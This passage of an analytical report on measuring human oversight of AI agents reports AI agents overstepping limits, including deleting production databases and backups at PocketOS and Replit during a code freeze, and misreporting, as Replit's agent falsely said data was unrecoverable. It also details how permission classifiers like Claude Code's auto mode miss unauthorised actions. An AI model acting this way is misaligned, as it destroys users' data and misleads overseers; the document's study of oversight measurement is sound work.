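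The harm to small firms was considerable, though it didn't endanger lives as it might have at a hospital. Reservations and new sign-ups disappeared, and some rental firms could find no records for people who had arrived to pick up their cars. Crane's company began reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

### How much data PocketOS recovered

Reports of the final loss conflict. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover data from the previous few months. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss". eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'* reports that the company restored a three-month-old backup, which left a major gap.

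These reports describe an early stage of the incident. Landymore says that PocketOS was working from the old backup when Crane published his first post, and that Railway later restored all the data. Good Morning America quotes Crane saying that Railway's chief executive "got our data restored within 30 minutes" of finding out. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab writes that the customer is "back up with all their data".

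PocketOS almost certainly got its data back, and probably all of it. Railway had an interest in saying so, but Crane's confirmation is more persuasive because he had publicly blamed Railway and contacted lawyers. He doesn't explicitly say in his quoted remarks that every record was recovered.

The 30 minutes understate how long it took to undo the deletion, because PocketOS had already been in trouble for more than 30 hours. A Railway employee told Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, that much of the delay arose because a support engineer thought someone was already working on the request. The deletion may have been fully reversed, but that couldn't undo the disruption to the rental firms over the weekend.

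Other Railway customers may not get the same result. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps disaster backups whether or not a customer has set up their own. But in a support thread about an unrelated crash, *PostgreSQL Service Crashed and Recent Data Is Missing After Restart*, Railway's automated assistant told a customer that the company had no internal snapshots of the database. It said Railway could not recover the missing data unless the customer had already enabled backups, though the assistant could have been wrong.

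### The Replit deletion and what agents say about recovery

In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit, a company that offers AI tools for building software, deleted a live database without permission while Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was trying it out. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped out data for more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent any changes to live systems.

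The agent told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. A Replit spokesperson later told IT Brew that the agent had hallucinated this, and that the company's saved checkpoints had made it possible to reverse the deletion. Replit's chief executive also said the data had been restored, according to eWeek. The company then had the agent search Replit's documentation so that it would give users more accurate information.

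The agent at PocketOS treated a destructive action as harmless, and the one at Replit described a recoverable loss as permanent, so neither agent's assessment was a sound basis for judging reversibility. A company can get better evidence by deleting a copy of a database and timing how long its staff take to restore it.

Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, adopted a similar practice after a Claude Code agent deleted his organisation's live database, an incident he described in March 2026. Chandler reports that Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours, after Grigorev upgraded to a plan with faster support. He then introduced daily restore tests, protection against deletion and backups in more places, and none of his preventive measures changed the agent.

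All three organisations apparently recovered their data, but that is a weak reason to move the deletion of a live database out of the top class. Three well-known cases are little evidence of how often recovery succeeds, and PocketOS recovered from a backup that it didn't control. An assessor should judge a deletion by the recovery that the company could count on beforehand, which may be none if nobody has tested the backups.

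### Why the tool's name is not enough

The command in the PocketOS case was called *volumeDelete*. Anyone sorting actions by name would probably put it in the most consequential class, and in this case they would be right. But the same command could have had very different consequences if one other circumstance had changed.

| If this had been different | Probable result of the same command |
|---|---|
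| The API had the same 48-hour delay as the website | PocketOS goes offline, but can undo the deletion itself |
| The token worked only in an unrelated project | Railway refuses the command and nothing happens |
| The volume held only test data | Developers lose some test data, and customers notice nothing |
| PocketOS had a recent, tested backup with another provider | PocketOS restores the data itself after an interruption |

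Railway added the delay to its API within days, so the same command became less consequential without any change to PocketOS's agent. A company that had classified the command a month earlier would have needed to reclassify it.

The opposite mistake, treating a consequential command as minor, is easier to miss. A harmless-sounding command, such as one that updates a setting, can disable a company's website if the credentials reach the live system. To classify either command properly, the company needs to record the credential's permissions, the environment and the state of the backups at the time of the action, as well as the tool's name.

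## Sorting actions into classes or giving them weights

Once a company has recorded how reversible an action is, what its credentials allow and how much it could affect, it has to turn those facts into a measure of oversight. One design sorts actions into a few classes and reports coverage for each. The other gives each action a weight, so that a deletion might count as much as a thousand reads, and combines all the actions into a single coverage ratio.

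### Tier schemes

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sorts actions by impact and reversibility in its guidance for companies that build agents, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources on how agents get permission to act, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) instead name the types of action that belong in the top tier.

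| Scheme | Least consequential | Middle | Most consequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Autonomous: the agent acts alone | Notify: the agent acts and the operator knows about it | Approve: a person must agree first |
| Surapani and colleagues | Low-risk reads: narrow credentials and a log | Medium-risk operations: a server or gateway checks each call | External messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments: the owner must approve again |

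Neither scheme requires human review for its middle class. One only notifies an operator, who can't stop the action, and the other has a server check the call. A company could therefore follow either scheme and have 0% coverage of its middle class. Both schemes imply 100% coverage of the top class, so week A's 25% means that 60 payments, deletions and mass messages went ahead without the required review.

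OpenAI used other tiers in Operator, a web-browsing agent it launched in January 2025. Operator asked for confirmation before steps such as placing an order, required the user to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email ("watch mode"), and refused some high-risk tasks, such as banking transactions. OpenAI replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and kept all three measures.

A refusal tier changes the coverage figure because refused actions never happen and so drop out of the denominator. If the agent in week A had refused 40 of the 60 high-consequence actions that nobody reviewed, coverage of the top class would have risen from 25% to 50% (20 of 40). The refusals would probably have made the company safer, but people would have reviewed no more actions than before.

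### A number for every action

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, ask how an insurer could price the damage that agents do. They start from a scale of irreversibility:

| Action | Irreversibility |
|---|---|
| Read, search or dry run | 0.00 |
| Write to a version-controlled file | 0.10 |
| Database insert with rollback | 0.20 |
| API call that is safe to repeat | 0.25 |
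| API call that is not safe to repeat | 0.55 |
| Write to an unversioned file | 0.60 |
| Reversible shell command | 0.65 |
| Delete with a way to restore | 0.70 |
| Email or other message to an outsider | 0.80 |
| Payment or other transaction that has gone through | 0.90 |
| Shell command that destroys data | 0.95 |
| Permanent deletion | 1.00 |

Xu and colleagues set these values by hand as defaults. The order is mostly sensible, but the gaps between the values are hard to defend. A reversible deletion gets seven times the value of a reversible edit, and only an eighth less than an email that nobody can recall.

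The irreversibility value then multiplies a weighted sum of four other ratings:

risk score = irreversibility × (blast radius + uncertainty + timing + attribution, each with its own weight)

Uncertainty is how unsure the agent is about the call, timing is where the call falls in the task, and attribution is how well the evidence would show that the agent caused a loss. Irreversibility multiplies everything else, so any action with an irreversibility of zero gets a score of zero.

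In one of their examples, an agent repairs date-handling code and then runs a migration, a bulk change to the structure or contents of a database, on a live system. Eight of the task's ten steps, such as reading files and running tests, score 0. The code edit scores 0.081 and the migration 0.621, so the migration accounts for 88% of the total. If a person reviewed only the migration, the oversight ratio would be 10%, or 88% if weighted by these scores. If a person reviewed everything except the migration, the two figures would be 90% and 12%.

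A company that wants to measure oversight should change parts of this method before using it. Read-only actions score zero even if they expose medical records. Attribution, which accounts for half of the weighted sum in financial tasks, makes sense for an insurer, who must decide whether a claim is valid. But an untraceable payment would score lower than a traceable one, even though people have at least as much reason to review it.

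Xu and colleagues also advise companies to override the default values where backups or approval workflows make an action easier to reverse. Backups are a good reason to lower a value, but lowering it for approvals would make a measure of oversight circular, because approvals are themselves a form of oversight.

### Probability, severity and blast radius

Instead of choosing a number by hand, a company can try to estimate the harm it should expect. Banks estimate losses on loans by multiplying the probability that a borrower defaults, the share of the debt they would then lose, and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt this to agents:

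expected harm ≈ probability of harmful action × severity × blast radius

Suppose an agent transfers $50,000. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it picks the wrong account. If it does, the company would expect to lose 40% of the money after trying to recover it. The expected harm is 0.001 × 0.4 × $50,000, or $20. Now suppose the agent edits a document, with a 1 in 100 chance of an error that costs $5 to fix. The expected harm is five cents, so the transfer should weigh 400 times as much as the edit.

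The probability is hard to estimate because harmful actions are rare, so the company needs records of many similar actions. If the real chance of a wrong transfer were 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, the weight would be 40 instead of 400. A company that has made 80 transfers without a mistake can't tell which rate is right, because such a record has a 92% chance at the higher rate and a 99% chance at the lower one. Past counts may also mislead when attackers are involved, because attackers change their methods.

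Nagaraj and Lee calculate the probability of harm for a whole session, not for one action. If each step has a probability *h* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. When *h* is 0.1%, that chance is 4.9% for 50 steps and 9.5% for 100. It grows slightly more slowly than the number of steps, although they describe it as growing faster. A weight for a single action should use *h*, because giving each of the 50 actions the session's 4.9% would count the same risk about 50 times.

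Estimating severity requires data on how bad the damage would be if nobody repaired it and how much of it people can usually repair. Nagaraj and Lee estimate the repairable share by multiplying the chance of noticing the harm in time by the chance of fixing it once noticed. If staff notice 80% of wrongful deletions before the backups expire and can then restore 90% of them, 28% of the damage remains. Restore tests can measure the restoration rate, but the detection rate has to come from incident records or drills.

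A company can measure blast radius by counting recipients or records, so it looks like the easiest factor to assess. Nagaraj and Lee argue that the count should cover everything the agent could reach under attack, including through permissions it holds but normally never uses. That requires an inventory of permissions as well as a log of past actions.

Multiplying three accurate averages can still underestimate the expected loss, because the worst values tend to occur together. A successful attack makes harmful actions more likely, hides them from the people who might repair them and gives the agent access to more systems. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages. They chose the parameters for illustration, so 2.1 isn't a correction factor for real data, but the product would usually be too low there too.

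Weighting also requires a common unit. The $20 and the five cents are comparable because both are money, but Nagaraj and Lee maintain that there is no defensible exchange rate between a dollar, an exposed customer record and a breach of regulations, and that setting one hides a value judgement inside a constant. A company can avoid some of this problem by calculating separate figures for financial loss and exposed data, but it then no longer has a single number.

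Whether to include probability in the weight depends on the purpose. Someone deciding where to send reviewers should include it. Including it in a published oversight figure is riskier, because a company that trusts its agent could assign a tiny probability to wrongful deletions, and the deletions would then hardly affect the figure.

### Multiplying ratings from 1 to 10

Few companies have the data described above, so many will be tempted to rate each factor from 1 to 10 and multiply the ratings. This is unsound because such ratings give an order without giving distances. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but nothing makes it twice as bad. Here is how the product can go wrong, with invented figures:

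| Action | Likelihood rating | Severity rating | Product | Actual likelihood | Actual loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a customer archive | 2 | 9 | 18 | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Sending an invoice | 5 | 4 | 20 | 1 in 200 | $1,000 | $5 |

Every rating is in the right order, but the invoice still ranks above a deletion whose expected loss is 200 times as large. This happens because the deletion would cause a thousand times the loss, but the ratings for loss are only 9 for the deletion and 4 for the invoice.

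Ratings can work if each step represents a fixed multiple, such as ten times the loss, as on earthquake magnitude scales. But the company would then have to add the ratings, because they are logarithms, and adding logarithms multiplies the underlying quantities. It would also have to use the same multiple for each factor and check that its raters apply it.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) scores agents at financial institutions partly by multiplying impact, from 1 to 10, by autonomy, from 1 to 5. An agent with an impact of 8 whose every action needs approval (autonomy 1) gets 8 points, and so does an agent with an impact of 2 whose routine actions nobody reviews (autonomy 4). Giving these agents the same score may be tolerable when deciding how thoroughly to test an agent before use. As a weight for measuring oversight, the score would also be circular, because the autonomy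 rating already depends on how much oversight the agent gets.

### The weighted ratio

Whatever the source of the weights, the calculation is the same:

weighted ratio = sum of the weights of reviewed actions ÷ sum of the weights of all actions

Take weights of 1 for a read, 10 for a reversible write and 100 for a high-consequence action. In week A, the reviewed actions add up to 7,200 + 6,440 + 2,000 = 15,640, and all actions to 9,000 + 9,200 + 8,000 = 26,200. The weighted ratio is 59.7%. Other weights give other answers:

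| Weights (read, reversible write, high-consequence) | Week A | Week B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (the plain oversight ratio) | 78.6% | 14.4% |
| 1, 2, 5 | 76.4% | 19.8% |
| 1, 10, 100 | 59.7% | 51.5% |
| 1, 10, 1,000 | 34.3% | 87.1% |

The reviewers' work is the same in every row, but Week A's figure can be 76% or 34% depending on how much worse someone thinks a deletion is than a read.

Giving the 80 high-consequence actions a weight of 5 barely changes the result, because they are so few that they still carry only 3.6% of the total weight. At a weight of 100 they carry 31%, and at 1,000, 81%. As the top weight grows further, the ratio approaches 25%, the coverage of the top class alone.

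Which week looks better also depends on the weights. If high-consequence actions have a weight of 100, week A still looks better than week B, even though people in week A missed three-quarters of the payments, deletions and mass messages. Week B looks better only if a high-consequence action weighs more than about 136 reads, with writes still at 10. Most people have no view on whether the weight should be 100 or 150.

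A company could cite either of two published papers for its weights, but the two would rank weeks A and B in opposite order. Narayanan and Nagaraj give each of an agent's tools a weight from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for irreversible writes such as wire transfers, with 2.5 for reversible writes. With these weights, week A gets 73.8% and week B 27.8%. With the irreversibility values from Xu and colleagues, which are 0 for reads, 0.10 for writes and 0.90 for the top class, week A gets 50.2% and week B 72.0%. Neither team designed its numbers for an oversight ratio, so this comparison isn't a test of their methods.

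Narayanan and Nagaraj noticed that many harmless items can dominate a sum. One agent in their simulation has 60 read-only tools and little else. Adding up the weights would place it near the most dangerous agents, so Narayanan and Nagaraj cap the total that tools can contribute. The 9,000 reads in the worked example also dominate the weighted ratio when the top weight is small.

Weights also don't remove the distortion from a changing mix of actions. In week C, coverage was five points higher than in week A in every class, but the agent did many more writes. The plain ratio fell by two points. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, the ratio rose by 11.5 points to 71.2%, which exaggerates the improvement because writes now make up most of the weight and reviewers check them far more often than payments.

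A company can avoid this by fixing each class's share of the result in advance, for example 10% for reads, 20% for reversible writes and 70% for the top class. Weeks A and C would then get 39.5% and 44.5%. The company still has to use judgement to set the shares, but a busy week of edits can no longer change them.

### What each design is good for

Weights are appropriate when the outcome that matters is a sum. An insurer pays the total of its claims, so it can accept a small loss on one customer if it has priced the whole group correctly. Xu and colleagues simulated such a group and compared a flat price per product with one based on the customer, the task and the agent's actions. The second method reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per task.

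Weights also help to allocate reviewers' time. Xu and colleagues recommend intervening when the expected loss avoided is greater than the cost of intervening. In the earlier example, a reviewer who catches half of all wrong transfers saves an average of $10 per transfer checked. If a check takes half a minute and the reviewer costs $40 an hour, each check costs about 33 cents. Checking a document edit could save at most five cents, so it isn't worth half a minute of the reviewer's time.

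They compared this rule with a simpler one that intervened whenever an agent used a delete, database or financial tool, using records of 1,000 coding tasks. The simpler rule intervened in 25.7% of tasks and left an average loss of $5,018 in the worst 5% of cases. The cost-based rule intervened in 18.8% of tasks and left an average loss of $3,069 in the worst 5%. This is decent evidence that relying on a list of dangerous tools wastes some of the reviewers' attention, but it is weakened because the losses are estimates from the same framework that decided where to intervene, not paid claims.

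Classes show better than weights whether people reviewed the actions that most needed it. If a company requires a person to approve every payment, reviewing only 20 of 80 payments breaks the rule, however many reads were reviewed. In a weighted ratio, thorough review of minor actions can make up for missed review of major ones. If an edit has a weight of 10 and a deletion 100, a reviewer could raise the figure as much by checking ten more edits as by checking one more deletion, though checking the edits would not help anyone harmed by an unreviewed deletion.

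For similar reasons, Surapani and colleagues warn against letting risk scores replace fixed rules for actions that must never happen without approval, such as sending personal data to an outside domain. They would use the score only to decide whether an action the rules already permit needs an extra check. Similarly, a company can publish its coverage of the top class and use weights internally to decide which of the remaining actions to review.

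### Are class boundaries any less arbitrary?

Someone who prefers weights could reply that classes only hide the arbitrariness. If the top class starts at $10,000, it excludes a payment of $9,999 and includes one of $10,001, whereas weights would treat the two almost identically. Classes are also a form of weighting, because coverage of the top class is a weighted ratio in which its actions count 1 and all others count 0.

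Where to draw the boundaries is a choice, and Amazon's own guidance draws them in different places. The three-tier scheme lets low-risk reversible actions proceed without approval. The baseline in AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lets only reads do so and requires one reviewer to approve even low-risk writes. The 920 reversible writes in the worked example would need no reviews under the three-tier scheme but 920 under the baseline, which would take nearly eight hours at half a minute each.

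Moving a boundary between classes can also change the result a great deal. Suppose the company moves 50 of those writes into the top class, and reviewers had checked 35 of them, the usual 70%. Week A's coverage of the top class then rises from 25% to 42% (55 of 130).

The objection that class boundaries are arbitrary is valid, but a reader can adjust for boundaries more easily than for weights. If the company reports 20 of 80 for the original actions and 35 of 50 for the additional ones, anyone who disagrees with the new boundary can go back to the original 25%. A reader can't break down a weighted ratio of 59.7% this way unless the company also publishes its weights and the counts for each class, which would mean publishing the class table anyway. Surapani and colleagues also leave the boundary to each company, and ask that it be explicit and open to audit.

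The objection is stronger inside the top class, where a $500 payment and the deletion of a live database each count as one action. Reviewers might choose the small payments because they are quick to check. Suppose the class includes 50 payments worth $1 million in total, and reviewers checked 15 of them, worth $40,000 in total. Coverage is 30% by number and 4% by value. It makes sense to report both figures for payments, since the dollar amounts are already in the log and nobody has to invent a weight.

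## Labelling actions automatically and checking the labels

To report coverage by class, a company has to assign a class to every action in its log. Labelling the 10,000 actions in the worked example by hand, at half a minute each, would take 83 hours, more than the 66 hours that people spent reviewing in week A. Software can instead look up a fixed label for each tool, apply rules to the command and its arguments, or have a language model judge the action in context. All three methods make mistakes, and when the top class is small, a few mistakes can change its coverage a great deal.

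### Fixed labels on tools

The Model Context Protocol, the standard behind the public tools that Stein counted, lets a developer attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool. A post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains what they mean and what client software should assume if the developer leaves them out:

| Hint | Meaning of "yes" | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No |
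| Destructive | Its changes may delete or overwrite things, not just add to them | Yes |
| Idempotent | Calling it again with the same arguments is safe | No |
| Open-world | It deals with people or systems outside its own environment | Yes |

By default, a tool without hints counts as potentially destructive. This caution is sensible when deciding whether to ask a user for confirmation, but it can badly distort a measurement because many developers publish servers without hints. Suppose that 900 of the 9,000 reads in week A used an unlabelled lookup tool, and that the company put every potentially destructive tool in its top class. The class would grow from 80 actions to 980. People reviewed 80% of reads, so the class's coverage would rise from 25% to 76% even though nobody had reviewed any more payments.

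The developer of a tool also writes its hints, and nothing in the protocol checks them. A malicious developer can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, and an honest one can mislabel a tool by mistake. A hint from an untrusted server therefore doesn't prove what the tool does, and the protocol requires client software to treat it as untrusted. During the original design discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use such information if it couldn't trust it. That question is easier to answer for a company that writes its own servers than for one that installs servers written by strangers.

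Even an accurate hint leaves out much of what determines an action's consequence class. No hint covers privilege or blast radius, so a tool that deletes scratch files and one that deletes live databases are both labelled destructive. The open-world hint also depends on how the developer defines "external", which can mean outside the company's network or outside a single computer.

### Why one label for a shell tool fails

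A shell tool runs whatever command the agent types, so its consequences vary more than those of almost any other tool:

| Command given to the same shell tool | Effect | Appropriate class |
|---|---|---|
| `cat report.txt` | Displays a file | Read |
| `mv report.txt archive/` | Moves the file to another folder | Reversible write |
| `dropdb customers` | Deletes the database named "customers" | High-consequence, if the database is live |

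A single label for the shell tool can't fit every command that agents run through it. In *SWE-chat*, shell commands made up more than 45% of coding agents' tool calls. If a company with similar agents labelled the tool by the worst it can do, it would put that same share of actions in its top class, though most would be harmless. Labelling the tool by what it usually does would leave every deletion agents made through the shell out of the top class.

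### Rules on commands and arguments

Rules label an action by the contents of its tool call. A company could put a payment in the top class if it exceeds $10,000, an email if it has more than 100 recipients, and a database deletion if the credentials give access to a live system. Rules work well when the tool records the relevant fact as a separate argument, as a payment tool does with the amount. They also take little compute and give the same label each time, and an auditor can read a rule and propose a different one if they disagree with it.

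Rules work less well on shell commands, because the text of a command may not determine its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine way to remove old build files and then rebuild a program. The instructions for "clean" are in a separate file in the project, so the same command can delete only files that the next build will recreate in one workspace, and the source code and its version history in another. A rule based only on the command's text must either flag it every time, which is usually unnecessary, or miss the rare case in which it destroys someone's work.

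Language models have the same problem if they see only a command's text. Wu and colleagues found that approval systems of both kinds tended to treat the harmful and harmless versions of a command alike. An approver that also saw a record of what the command had done in an isolated copy of the workspace could usually tell the two versions apart.

Someone who labels actions after the fact can often use the log to see what each action touched, for example from a list of changed files. The label should depend on what the action touched, not on whether it turned out well. A $50,000 payment to the right account still belongs in the top class, because one wrong digit would have sent the money to a stranger.

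### A language model that judges the action in context

A model can combine facts that no rule-writer thought to combine. Cursor, whose coding agent deleted the PocketOS database, has since built a classifier that decides whether an agent's next action may proceed. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that a command such as `python script.py` can't be judged on its own, because its effects depend on what the script contains. The classifier can therefore open files and search the workspace before it decides.

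Cursor's engineers first tested the classifier on real work. They took about 12 hours of their own developers' sessions, removed common duplicates and labelled the remaining 6,122 rows. Serious harms were too rare in these sessions to test for, so the engineers generated artificial cases, such as an agent reading secrets or changing production data. When they changed the classifier's categories, they had to relabel the test set. A company that redefines its consequence classes also has to relabel its test set, and if it doesn't relabel actions from earlier weeks, the new definitions will look like a change in oversight.

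The engineers also ran the classifier repeatedly on the same case. When its answers were inconsistent, such as allowing an action six times and blocking it four times, their instructions were usually too vague. Finding doubtful labels this way takes little effort, but it doesn't catch errors when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

A model that assigns consequence classes needs the class definitions and the logged facts about credentials, environment and backups. Its input shouldn't include whether a person approved the action, because that could make the measure circular.

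### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode uses all three methods. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sets out the order in which it checks an action:

1. Auto mode allows tools on a fixed list that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. It also applies the user's own rules about what to allow, except for very broad ones that would let an agent run any code it liked.
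2. It allows edits to files inside the project, on the grounds that people can review these through version control.
3. It sends everything else to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

The classifier has two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons through the decision. Both stages receive only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations, which could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker.

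On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The company then tested the classifier on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised while trying to help. The two stages together missed 17% of these, and the filter alone missed 6.6%, so the second stage caused many of the misses.

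The 17% is a rough estimate because it amounts to about nine actions. By the usual statistical formula, the true rate could be from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed. There is no way to know whether the classifier would have done better or worse on those.

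In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said earlier for consent. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants a model to sort actions by consequence alone, without judging permission.

A company also can't use the verdicts of such a classifier as consequence classes, because the classifier may be right to allow a high-consequence action, such as deleting a live database, if the user clearly asked for it. Anthropic later had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes separate scales for severity and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. On the severity scale, 0 is a fully reversible action in the local workspace, 7 is harm on the level of deleting rows from a production database, and 10 is irreversible harm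 to a whole company. These examples make the scale easier to apply consistently than the 1-to-10 risk scores in Anthropic's study of tool calls, which had no criteria for each level. However, the model graded whole sessions, not single actions.

Anthropic began making auto mode the default on several of its plans in August 2026, after tests in which auto mode blocked more dangerous commands than human testers did. According to its documentation, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. No human has reviewed the actions that the classifier lets through, so a company that turns on auto mode should expect its human review coverage to fall.

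### An independent test with ambiguous instructions

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the feature's launch post, warned that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or the classifier had too little information about the environment. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested ambiguous instructions. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs or restarting a faulty service. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many targets they covered, and whether they concerned a test system or a live one. For each request, they fixed in advance which items the agent was allowed to touch.

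The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected items outside the permitted set, and auto mode let 115 of the 142 through.

| | Everyday work at Anthropic | Deliberately ambiguous tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions tested | 52 | 142 |
| Share missed | 17% | 81.0% |
| Other actions tested | 10,000 calls | 111 |
| Share wrongly blocked | 0.4% | 19.8% |

The two miss rates differ mainly because Ji and colleagues deliberately made their test hard. They placed permitted and forbidden items side by side, so that a user's own old job might differ from a colleague's by a few characters. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, where overstepping may be more conspicuous. Ji and colleagues say their figure isn't comparable with the 17% and doesn't contradict it.

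Part of the 81% miss rate comes from file edits that auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. These made up 93 of the 253 actions, and 51 of them were unauthorised. The classifier judged the other 160 actions, where it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. It would therefore have done badly on this test even without the rule that allows those edits.

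The test also counted every unauthorised action equally, whether the agent had cancelled a colleague's trial job or restarted a live service. Auto mode missed 88.1% of the unauthorised actions on low-impact systems and 74.7% on high-impact ones. However, the share of authorised actions that it blocked also rose, from 9.2% on low-impact systems to 34.8% on high-impact ones.

Neither study gives a miss rate that another company can adopt, so a company has to test a labeller on its own agents' actions to learn how often it errs. A team whose staff give vague instructions on shared systems should probably expect a rate above 17%, but the 81% comes from one model, run once per request, in April 2026. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context. It now checks, for example, whether a code repository is public before the agent sends anything there, and whether a command would discard unsaved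 work.

### Disagreement over what is risky

Such a test needs correct labels to compare against, and people may not agree on them. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) measured how much raters disagreed about 125 actions by coding agents. The raters were three personas played by a language model, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Each labelled every action as "safe", "needs approval" or "block".

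Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. This statistic compares the agreement among several raters with what they would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these raters achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Agreement varied widely between pairs, with a two-rater kappa of 0.71 for the cautious and compliance personas but only 0.42 for the cautious and pragmatic ones. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 of the 125 actions as safe and the cautious one labelled 45, so if each had chosen which actions needed a person's attention, the pragmatic persona would have picked 38 and the cautious one 80.

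The agreement score of 0.52 is weak evidence of how much human reviewers would agree. Turan told the three personas to take different attitudes to risk, which builds in some disagreement, but they all share one underlying model, and real people might differ in more ways. The set of actions was also deliberately hard, with 54 ambiguous ones, such as installing a software package, and 23 disguised or deceptive ones. Raters would presumably agree more often on an ordinary log, where most actions are simple reads.

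A high rate of agreement on an ordinary log can be misleading. Suppose two people sort 10,000 actions, each puts 100 in the top class, and only 50 are the same. They agree on 99% of all actions, because both left 9,850 out of the top class. They agree on a third of the 150 actions that at least one of them put in the top class. Kappa is 0.49, which reflects their disagreement about the top class much better than the 99% does.

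Clear written definitions probably help, because it should be easier to agree on whether a payment exceeds $10,000 than on whether it is "risky". Ji and colleagues also used a language model to label actions, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44, for a kappa of 0.82. The person and the model both applied a fixed list of permitted items, whereas Turan's personas had to decide how much risk was acceptable. The two studies differ in other ways, so the gap between 0.82 and 0.52 doesn't measure the benefit of good definitions.

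### How labelling errors change reported coverage

Even if everyone agrees on the right labels, a labeller with low error rates can give a badly wrong count for a rare class. Suppose an automatic labeller catches 90% of the 80 high-consequence actions in the worked example and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,920. It would flag about 171 actions, 72 correctly and 99 wrongly, which is more than twice the true number.

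| Week A | High-consequence actions | Other actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |
| Flagged as high-consequence | 72 | 99 | 171 |
| Flagged and reviewed | 18 | 78 | 96 |

Only 42% of the 171 flagged actions belong in the top class. The 1% error rate applies to so many ordinary actions that the wrong flags outnumber the right ones. In week A, people reviewed 25% of the high-consequence actions and 79% of the others, so the company would report a coverage of

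(42% × 25%) + (58% × 79%) ≈ 56%

The reported figure is more than twice the true one. The same labeller would also make week A look better than week B. In week B, people reviewed all the high-consequence actions but only 13.7% of the rest, so the company would report 50% instead of 100%.

These results assume that labelling errors are independent of review, meaning that people reviewed the 72 high-consequence actions the labeller caught at the same rate as the eight it missed, and the 99 wrongly flagged actions at the same rate as other ordinary actions. This assumption often fails. For example, a labeller is more likely to wrongly flag an edit than a file read. If all 99 wrong flags were reversible writes, which people reviewed less often than reads in week A and more often in week B, the reported figures would be 51% and 71%. Week B would then correctly look better, but both figures would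 still be far from the true values.

The assumption fails completely if the company uses the same labels to decide what people review. If reviewers see every flagged action and nothing else, reported coverage of the top class is 100%, however many dangerous actions the labeller missed. True coverage in this example is 90%. If the labeller had caught only half of the dangerous actions, true coverage would be 50%, but reported coverage would still be 100%.

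When labels and review are independent, wrong flags distort the reported figure much more than misses do. If the labeller caught all 80 high-consequence actions but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, the company would report 55% for week A, hardly better than before. If it caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, the company would report 32%. With the error rates that Anthropic published for auto mode, 17% for misses and 0.4% for wrong flags, the company would report 45%.

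### Checking a sample by hand

The remedy is to take a random sample from every class the labeller assigned, have people label it, and use the results to correct the estimate. The human labellers shouldn't see the automatic label or know whether anyone reviewed the action, because either could influence their labels.

A single random sample from the whole log isn't enough to check the labels. Checking 50 actions was informative for Ji and colleagues because more than half of the actions in their test were unauthorised. In a log where 0.8% of actions are high-consequence, a random sample of 50 would contain fewer than one of them on average.

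The company should start by having people check all 171 flagged actions, which would take less than six hours at two minutes each. They would find that 72 belong in the top class and that 18 of those had been reviewed. That gives a coverage of 25% and removes the error from wrong flags.

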